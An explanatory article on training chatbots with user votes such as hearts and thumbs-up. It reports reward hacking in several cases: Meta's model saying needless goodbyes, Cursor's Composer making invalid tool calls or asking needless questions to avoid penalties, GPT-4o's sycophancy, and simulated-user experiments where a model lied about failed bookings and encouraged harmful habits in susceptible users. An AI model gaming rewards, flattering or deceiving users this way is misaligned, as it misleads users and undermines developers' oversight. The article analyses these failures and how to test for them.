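The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict hearts from a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%, which inflates the predicted probabilities unless the developer corrects them. The inflation does not change how the responses rank. The team trained the policy by picking the best of four responses, so they would pick the same one with or without the correction.

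They labelled every response without a heart as a negative example. However, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that this kind of data has no definite negatives.

Each heart belongs to a different conversation, so the team also checked whether labels on single responses can teach a model to rank two responses to the same prompt. They took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one response at random from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the comparisons, and the gap shrank with more data. This is encouraging, but as in the KTO tests that split comparisons, these labels did not depend on the prompt, whereas real hearts do.

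On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model scored a response with a heart above one without 85% of the time. Hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a model could do well on this test just by recognising the subject. In a second test that avoids this problem, the team had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, and compared each version's average score with the change in hearts it had produced in live use. The correlation was 0.95, but with only ten versions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. None of the ten had been trained to raise the score, so the result doesn't show that the score stays accurate once a policy is optimised against it.

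Han and colleagues found that high-scoring responses were often warm or empathetic, or were farewells. The reward model was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and they concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. The model also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because people rarely press a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering such examples out of the training data with a small safety classifier barely helped, so the team left them in and relied on a separate safety reward.

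### Weighting hearts against other rewards

The team trained three versions of the policy, all starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each version had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Only the weight on Love varied. It was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which is 0%, 9% or 23% of the total weight. Paid annotators had supplied the comparisons used for the helpfulness and safety rewards.

Each reward model scored responses to its own set of prompts: instructions and reasoning problems for the helpfulness model, prompts designed to provoke harmful answers for the safety model, and ordinary users' prompts for the Love model. This arrangement comes from *The Perfect Blend* by Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), who argue that no single weighting of the rewards suits every prompt. For example, weighting helpfulness at 90% and harmlessness at 10% may work well for a safe request but produce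 a risky answer to a dangerous one.

Separate prompts also avoid a problem of scale. The helpfulness scores averaged about 1.5 and the Love scores about 0.02, so if the team had added them for each response, Love would have had little influence at any of these weights. The same problem can arise with rewards on the same scale. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) notes that equal weights do not give rewards equal influence if one varies more than another.

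The drawback of separate prompts is that nothing scores the answers to the Love prompts for helpfulness. An unhelpful response that attracts hearts can score highest in its group of four, and only the training on other prompts counteracts this.

### The live test

Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The heart counts below are calculated from the paper's rounded base rate of 0.1%.

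| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average Love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The Love score rose by 18% and 33%, so it predicted the right order but overstated both gains.

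The larger gain is well supported, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 37%. The interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 19%, which is too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. The team randomised users, and one user can press the heart many times. If this clustering raised the variance by just 17%, the smaller gain would no longer be statistically significant.

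Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a Bradley-Terry score mean little because the score has no fixed zero. Differences between scores are meaningful, and a gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the original model's answer to the third version's about 56% of the time, while a gap of 0.07 implies about 52%. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions trained on Love. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that helpfulness and safety were maintained, but these figures don't support that claim.

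The extra hearts came mostly from role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where hearts were already common. The responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

### "Bye! Sending love!"

The version with the highest Love weight started ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye after every message. In another example, the high-scoring reply to a user's greeting was that it had been nice chatting.

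People often press the heart as they leave, so many responses with hearts in the training data were farewells. Responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned to predict hearts for farewells whether or not the user was already leaving. Both versions trained on Love also produced about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

By the second version in the live test, the share of responses containing "bye" had already nearly tripled and follow-up questions had halved, although the paper's summary of the test lists visible reward hacking only for the third. The team saw no repeated goodbyes when it read examples from the second version, so the change could be measured before the team noticed it in the responses.

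Goodbyes explain little of the 28% rise in hearts. If a response with "bye" gets about twice as many hearts as others, raising the share of such responses from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only two or three percentage points to the total. Most of the rise must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. Removing the goodbyes would therefore preserve most of the gain, as well as any harm from the warmer tone.

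Han and colleagues limited the hacking by lowering the weight. They suggest a better remedy for later work, which is to reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. Suppose both rewards run from 0 to 1, helpfulness has a weight of 0.7, and both models score these two replies to "Hello":

| Reply | Helpfulness | Love | Total at Love weight 0.1 | Total at 0.3 | Total at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
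| Returns the greeting and asks a question | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Says goodbye | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The goodbye scores higher overall than the greeting when the Love weight is above 0.35. If a reply must score at least 0.7 for helpfulness before its Love score counts, the greeting scores higher at every weight. With a Bradley-Terry helpfulness model, the minimum has to be set relative to the score of another response to the same prompt, such as the original model's.

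Xu and colleagues use constraints of this kind, applied by programs and judge models that mark each response as passing or failing. For example, a reward counts in favour of a solution to a mathematics problem only if the answer is right. In their experiments, ordinary PPO training eventually damaged the model's coding ability, while training with constraints kept improving it.

### Do annotators or voters represent users better?

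Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, so training on their judgments optimizes the model for the researchers' idea of a good answer rather than the users'. This argument has some merit, because annotators have to guess what the user wanted.

But hearts don't represent users in general either. Users send them for one response in a thousand, mostly in emotional conversations, and seldom after getting working code. Users also can't judge claims about subjects they don't know, which is one reason a model trained to predict their hearts is so poor at recognising facts. The evidence that the third version had become less helpful came from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons.

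A second team at Meta tried several user signals and decided against using any of them as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user would reply within ten minutes, and found four problems:

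- **Delay.** Users skip the thumbs-up on a useful clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward favours long answers over questions.
- **Endings.** Users often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. The team links this to the sycophancy for which OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update of April 2025.
- **Subject.** The ratio of positive to negative votes differs greatly between, say, romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict votes from the subject alone.
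- **Mood.** The predictions depend too much on how happy the user already was in earlier turns.

Nie and colleagues used annotators' comparisons as the main reward. They kept two of the user signals, thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, to help choose which responses to fine-tune on, and rebuilt this set of responses once for each new version. The first Meta team also trained on chosen responses, but repeated the choice over about 10,000 steps, which gave the policy far more opportunity to exploit the reward.

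Their project has a different weakness. Its stated goal is engagement, meaning how many people use the characters and how much. Annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were, and the team judged each version by its use in a seven-day test. The best versions raised the breadth of engagement by up to 8.8% and its depth by up to 19.4%. Like retention, these figures don't measure whether the extra use was good for anyone.

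### When accepting a suggestion is the vote

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Every suggestion is either accepted or rejected, so Cursor can train on these votes directly, without a reward model.

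The reward sets a threshold for when to make a suggestion. In the post's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so it is worth showing only when $p$ is above 25%. Rewards of $1-c$ and $-c$ set the threshold at any chosen level $c$. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further edits elsewhere in the code.

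In 2022, the rival assistant GitHub Copilot filtered its suggestions with a small separate model, according to an outside analysis that Jain cites. The model appeared to use 11 features to estimate the chance that a user would accept a suggestion, and Copilot hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to make fewer bad suggestions.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. For example, if users previously saw 100 suggestions and accepted 30, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. The benefit was fewer interruptions. A higher acceptance rate alone would not have shown that the model still made about as many useful suggestions.

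A recorded rejection may not mean that the programmer disliked the suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system of this kind that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit. A programmer who spends more than ten seconds reading a long suggestion would therefore count as rejecting it.

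### Two loopholes in Composer

Composer is Cursor's model for larger tasks, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In a live test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

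In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on the feedback in users' follow-up messages, including what the users had asked for. This improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first involved invalid tool calls, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Cursor initially discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. For example, if success earns 1 and failure earns −1, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success earns −0.4 on average, which is worse than having the example discarded. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in training and treating them as failures.

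In the second loophole, the model started putting off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made, so asking a question carried no risk. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

In both cases, the model got a higher reward for doing nothing than for trying. Tab can also do nothing by design, since the reward for showing no suggestion is 0, but the programmer then just keeps typing. If Composer does nothing when someone asks it to fix a bug, the bug remains. The opposite happened at Meta, where the model asked too few questions because users rarely gave hearts to questions. A developer should therefore work out the reward for asking a question, refusing or giving up, and compare each with the average reward for an honest attempt at a hard task.

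Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder in live training because real users notice when a model stops being useful. This applies only to failures that users can see and the reward measures. Cursor detected the model's excessive questions by monitoring how often it edited code.

### Which prompts, and how often to retrain

Tab's training method gives a correct update only if the suggestions come from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. GitHub, by contrast, has updated its next-edit model in separate major releases.

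A system based on hearts needs a reward model to work at that pace, because a million responses contain only about a thousand hearts and any one wording has little effect on them. A reward model removes that limit, but it goes out of date itself. When Nie and colleagues trained one on comparisons collected up to late September 2024, it predicted 72.5% of the choices in the September batch and 57.2% of those in the October batch. After they added October's data and retrained, accuracy on the October batch rose to 72.1%.

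Prompts go out of date too. In a live test, training on prompts from conversations with the latest model rather than older versions increased the depth of engagement by 10.6% and its breadth by 1.6%.

Nie and colleagues trained on recent prompts whose responses varied widely in score, since this variation indicates that the model can do better on them. Choosing the prompts with the lowest average reward, where the model seems to be struggling, selected four times too many romantic and role-playing prompts because the reward model gave systematically lower scores to long conversations.

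A model can also learn unwanted behavior from conversation histories. In one experiment, the team removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not affect the score. The model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 training steps. The team attributes this to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the prompts, and now cleans those turns before training.

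Fast retraining limits what a vote can reflect. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, so their feedback can reflect whether an edit works but not a bug that appears a week later. Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but more informative, because the user will judge a finished result.

### What should stop a release

Han and colleagues propose using the Love score, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to block releases that users would like less. The score is useful for catching an accidental loss of warmth in a model trained for something else. It is not a safeguard for a model trained on the score itself, because the version that kept saying goodbye scored highest of the three.

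A very high reward-model score can be a warning sign. According to a reward model, the twelfth version of Nie and colleagues' model beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations with users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. In live use, the breadth of engagement did not improve and its depth fell by 2.9%. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60%, treats anything above 65% as a sign of over-optimisation, and checks whether results differ between the two sets of conversations. These limits come from a handful of releases of one product, so other developers would need to find their own.

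Cursor runs each new version of Composer through a set of coding tests before releasing it. These tests can catch a loss of ability but may miss a change in how the model behaves, such as asking too many questions.

Developers can detect changes in a model's manner from relatively few responses by counting words and phrases. A live test at Meta's rate would need about 6 million prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% change in hearts. Detecting the rise in "bye" from 0.72% to 2.0% takes only about 1,300 responses from each version, and no users have to see them. The developer doesn't need to guess the word in advance, because a program can compare how often every common phrase appears in the old and new models' responses. Nie and colleagues track phrases, emojis, formatting and length in this way, both in the model's output and in the responses the reward model prefers.

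No check before release can measure slow effects such as dependence or lost trust, and a seven-day test will probably miss them too. A developer can look for them by leaving a small random group of users on the old model for several months and then asking both groups whether the chatbot has helped them.

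## How training on user approval goes wrong, and how to check for it

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then used. Four days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. One change in the update was a reward based on users' votes.

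### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest account. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like a response. The April update added a reward computed from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

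OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the votes had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also thought that memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the vote reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much the votes contributed.

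Changes that each look safe can do harm in combination. Suppose a model can give an honest answer or a flattering one, the reference model gives each half the time, and $\beta = 0.05$. The honest answer's reward is originally 0.2 higher, and each of two changes reduces that difference by 0.1.

| Changes included | Lead of the honest answer | Flattering answers from the best policy |
|---|---|---|
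| Neither | 0.2 | 2% |
| Either one | 0.1 | 12% |
| Both | 0 | 50% |

The combined reward never gives flattering answers a higher score, yet half the answers become flattering. Either change alone makes 12% of answers flattering, which could easily go unnoticed in a general quality test.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. OpenAI's A/B tests measure votes, users' choices between responses, and how much they use the product. Because the model had been trained to earn votes, its success on a test that partly counted votes gave OpenAI little independent evidence. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the model based on the users' reactions and later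 called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, steer the model away from sycophancy in training, and let users choose among several default personalities. In the later post, OpenAI added that problems such as sycophancy and hallucination could now block a release even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised sycophancy tests before release, a trial phase for volunteers, more weight on hands-on testing, and clearer announcements. Neither post says that OpenAI will stop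 using votes as a reward.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, commented that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. He thought the April update was the first to use such a reward. The first post is less clear on this, since it describes votes as one of the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models how to behave. Steven Adler, who also used to work at OpenAI, praised the company for admitting that it had no sycophancy tests and hoped it would write a test for every goal in its published guidelines for model behaviour. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, opposed using any reward from users. He argued that a model that games a mathematics score produces bad proofs, while one that games users' reactions learns to manipulate people.

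### When the better assistant gets lower ratings

Shear's objection matters most if people often approve of things that don't benefit them. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) tested the reverse case, an assistant that helped people more but pleased them less. In this Microsoft Research study, 297 people used an AI model to write two workplace briefs, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid work. For the first brief, about half the participants worked through panels of questions about the brief's purpose, its readers and how to divide up the task. The others used an ordinary chat window. Everyone wrote the second brief without the panels.

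| | With panels | Without panels |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the first brief | 27.8 | 16.4 |
| Mental workload during the first brief (1 to 10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Remembered the first topic three days later | 65% | 46% |
| Remembered the second topic three days later | 54% | 38% |

A judge model scored the briefs from 1 to 4. The panels raised the score by 0.09 points on the first brief and by 0.07 on the second, which everyone wrote without them. Human raters read 107 of the briefs and found larger gains of 0.44 and 0.43. Formatting may explain part of these gains, because the raters saw the original formatting and people who had used the panels wrote more headings. Participants rated the assistant with panels 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control of it.

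This rating may have been reasonable. By the judge model's figures, people spent eleven extra minutes to gain less than a tenth of a point, which someone with a deadline could call unhelpful. But they gave the rating straight after the first brief, before they could have noticed any effect on their second brief or their memory. Training on such ratings would remove the panels and these later benefits. The evidence on memory is the weakest, because only 159 people answered the follow-up survey. The ratings were also survey answers, which may differ from the votes that users choose to give.

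Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to be objective, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no added instructions. Each of 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one version. On five-point scales, after statistical adjustment, the objective version scored 0.78 lower for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust than the version with no added instructions.

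The ratings did not differ significantly between the ordinary model and either sycophantic version, perhaps because the ordinary model was already very agreeable. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the ordinary model ended up correct 60% of the time and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. A reward based on ratings like these would push a model away from independence and would not stop it from becoming more sycophantic.

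Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their results don't show participants choosing a false answer over a true one. The objective version may also have sounded colder, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its disagreement. Naveed and Fain cite earlier experiments in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic answers even when those answers affected their judgment.

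Approval may also be unrelated to benefit. *Supporting Without Taking Over (2026)* reports no significant link between how often 110 people liked an assistant's prompts for gratitude writing and how much their wellbeing changed. This is weak evidence, because people liked about 87% of the prompts and a sample this small could easily miss a modest correlation.

### Approval of conversations that may do harm

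Real votes show a similar pattern in more serious situations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had voted on between late 2024 and late 2025. A second model classified each conversation by whether it could lead the user to believe something false, adopt a value judgment that was not their own, or act against their own values. Examples include Claude confirming that the user is the target of a conspiracy, declaring a partner "toxic", and writing a break-up message for the user to send unchanged.

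Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so more favourable voting on personal topics does not fully explain it.

They then looked for signs that the harm had happened. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a judgment that was not theirs, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The method partly explains the low rate, because the signs of harm included expressions of regret, and a person who has just written "it wasn't me" about a message is unlikely to press thumbs-up. Someone who still believes a conspiracy theory has nothing to regret. Votes may therefore never show that a user has adopted a false belief, even though they can register a bad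 action once the user sees its consequences.

These are correlations. One vote covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. Anthropic also notes in its summary that people are more likely to vote on conversations that stand out. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week, only about 1 in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs.

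Sharma and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary reward model would select against this kind of answer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit it, sampled 32 responses to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Picking from more responses did not much change the share of risky answers, so on these prompts the reward model would not have offset a vote reward that favoured them. The grader that identified risky answers was noisy, which may have hidden a small effect.

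### Training on simulated votes

Unlike these studies, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on the approval it measured, using simulated users. The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users played by another language model, which also rated its replies. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down, trained the model on them with KTO, and began the next round with the new model.

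| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Wants approval for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip | Cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion in the question | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

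The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these first experiments every user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy setting, so Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible. The susceptible users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the other users were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group and behaved properly with everyone else. It did so even when it was not told that these users were gullible.

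A small share of susceptible users is enough for a model to learn harmful behaviour toward them, because the RLHF objective sets the optimal policy separately for each prompt. If the prompt shows what kind of user is asking, the optimal response to a susceptible user is the same whether such users make up 2% of the population or all of it. Their rarity only slows learning. If the prompt gave no clue, feedback from the 98% who dislike the harmful response would outweigh the feedback from the other 2%. Memory and personalisation give a model more clues about the user.

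Williams and colleagues first tried mixing public safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was. They also tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. They tested four versions of this filter, including one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and one that added the harmful conversations to the thumbs-down examples. The filters often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

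Existing benchmarks mostly failed to detect the damage. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they matched the original model's. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before it replied, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading a model's stated reasons is a poor check on this kind of training.

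The study's main weakness is that the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and told the simulated users how to react. They concede that the advice setting in particular is unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if a small minority of real people vote this way, and cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about facts and code. The GPT-4o update and the votes on Claude conversations fit the broader claim that approval can reward harmful validation, but neither shows a model learning to single out susceptible users.

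Some people may cast false votes to steer a model, so a developer should limit how much a few accounts can influence training.

### What a thumbs-down is good for

OpenAI defends votes with the remark that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". This is plausible, and it supports using thumbs-down votes to find faults. It does not show that training on them is safe. Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 responses of four kinds:

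| Kind of response | Responses | Share with a thumbs-down | Thumbs-down votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault that the user notices | 15,000 | 4% | 600 |
| Fault that the user misses | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 |
| Correct but unwelcome | 4,000 | 3% | 120 |
| Good and welcome | 78,000 | 0.1% | 78 |

Three quarters of the thumbs-down votes mark a real fault, so OpenAI's remark holds here. Yet a correct but unwelcome answer is 30 times as likely to get a thumbs-down as an answer with an error the user misses. A model trained on these votes would learn to fix visible faults, but also to stop telling people things they don't want to hear. Removing the thumbs-up votes from training would not prevent this.

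Reading the 801 rejected responses would uncover 603 faults, compared with about 144 in 801 random responses. Rejections are therefore an efficient way to find faults, and a developer can train on those that a reviewer confirms. But three of the 603 faults are hidden errors, and only a check of random responses would reveal that there are 3,000 of these in total. A thumbs-up is less useful, since users can approve of a response because they missed its error.

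### Testing for sycophancy before release

To test a model for sycophancy, researchers ask it the same question twice and change only what the user seems to want. The user might state an opinion, claim to have written the poem under review, or insist on a wrong answer. If the response changes when the facts have not, the model is following the user. Naveed and Fain ran several published tests on their four versions.

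| Test result | Objective | No added instructions | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the user's framing of a situation | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Clears both sides of the same conflict of blame | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Gives warmer feedback once the user says "I really like" the work | 65% | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| Correct after repeated pushback | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
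| Correct on general knowledge, without pushback | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |

The last row shows why ordinary benchmarks miss sycophancy, since all four versions score about the same on knowledge. The test of feedback on users' work doesn't distinguish the ordinary model from the strongly sycophantic one, but the pushback test clearly does. A developer who ran only the feedback test would have seen no reason to hold back the worst version. Another model did much of the grading, so people should check a sample of its scores.

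The test set should include cases where the user is right. Without them, a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score for resisting pushback, even though it would also reject valid corrections.

Public tests detected little in the models that Williams and colleagues trained, so the developer also needs to test with prompts from the product itself, especially from the kinds of conversation that supplied the votes. One useful test is to keep the request the same but change the description of the user from independent to dependent on the chatbot. Some differences between the responses are appropriate, such as a gentler tone, but encouraging a harmful habit in only one of the two users is not.

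### Training with and without the votes

A sycophancy score is more informative when compared with the score of a model that differs in only one respect. The developer can train two models from the same starting point, with the same data and other rewards, and give only one of them the vote reward. Meta could link its model's needless goodbyes to the heart reward because it had also trained a version without that reward.

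A test with about 100 responses from each model has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flattery from 2% to 12% of answers, as in the example with two changes. Detecting a smaller rise takes more responses. A second training run of each model would show how much the results vary by chance.

When an update combines several changes, the developer should also test the effect of removing each one from the final model. In the example, adding either change to the original model raises flattery by 10 percentage points, while removing either from the final model lowers it by 38. OpenAI often tests adjustments independently before combining them, but tests of that kind show only the 10-point effect. With three changes, the removal tests take three extra training runs. That is expensive for a large model, but the developer can try it on a smaller one first.

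### Expert review of the best-rated responses

To find sycophancy, developers have to read the responses users praise as well as the ones they complain about. A reviewer can take the responses with a thumbs-up or the highest predicted approval, mix them with random responses to similar prompts, and judge them all without seeing the ratings. If the praised responses contain more errors or more empty agreement than the random ones, the votes are rewarding the wrong behavior. The most revealing responses are probably those with a high vote reward and low scores on the other rewards.

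Reviewers need information that the user lacked. In the booking experiment, the conversation alone would look like good service, and a reviewer couldn't detect the lie without the record of the failed booking. To check a medical answer, a reviewer needs to know medicine.

In April 2025, OpenAI's testers noticed something odd about a model update, but the company released it because the metrics looked good. It helps to decide in advance how to act on reviewers' doubts. For example, if two reviewers independently report the same change in behaviour, the release could wait until someone has measured it. This would have delayed OpenAI's update by a few days.

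### Results by group

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If a model starts to encourage harmful habits in half its conversations with 2% of users, the overall rate of such conversations rises by one percentage point. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 20 with those users, too few to measure the problem well. The developer has to deliberately collect more conversations with users like these and report the results separately.

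The results are easiest to divide by subject. In the Claude sample, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of the kinds that Sharma and colleagues studied, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Software made up about 40% of use, so its low rate pulls down any overall figure. It is also useful to separate conversations that show signs of distress, since about 1 in 300 came from users who seemed severely vulnerable. Sorting people this way raises privacy concerns. Sharma and colleagues had a program classify and summarise the conversations so that no researcher read an individual's messages.

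Comparisons over time that rely on votes need care. Risky conversations became more common among the conversations Claude users voted on, but Sharma and colleagues could not say why. As models improve, users have fewer simple failures to complain about, and this alone would increase the share of other conversations, including risky ones, that receive votes.

### Asking again later

Some consequences take days to appear. A developer can contact a random sample of users after a few days and ask what happened: whether they sent the message, whether the code still works, whether they would make the same decision again. This is better than asking for another rating, because people can remember a pleasant conversation fondly even if the advice failed. The developer can also ask a random group left on the old model the same questions to see what the update changed.

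Many people won't reply. In the Microsoft experiment, about half the participants did not return three days later, even with a chance of a reward. The return rates were nearly the same with and without the panels, at 49% and 50%. This makes the comparison more credible, but different kinds of people may still have dropped out of each group.

Asking users for feedback later can also miss false beliefs. The Claude users who seemed to have adopted them continued to approve of the conversations, and most expressed no regret. Asking them again after a week, or giving more weight to long-term satisfaction as OpenAI promised, could therefore reward the model for the same false claims. Catching these claims requires checking what the model told people against evidence from outside the conversation.
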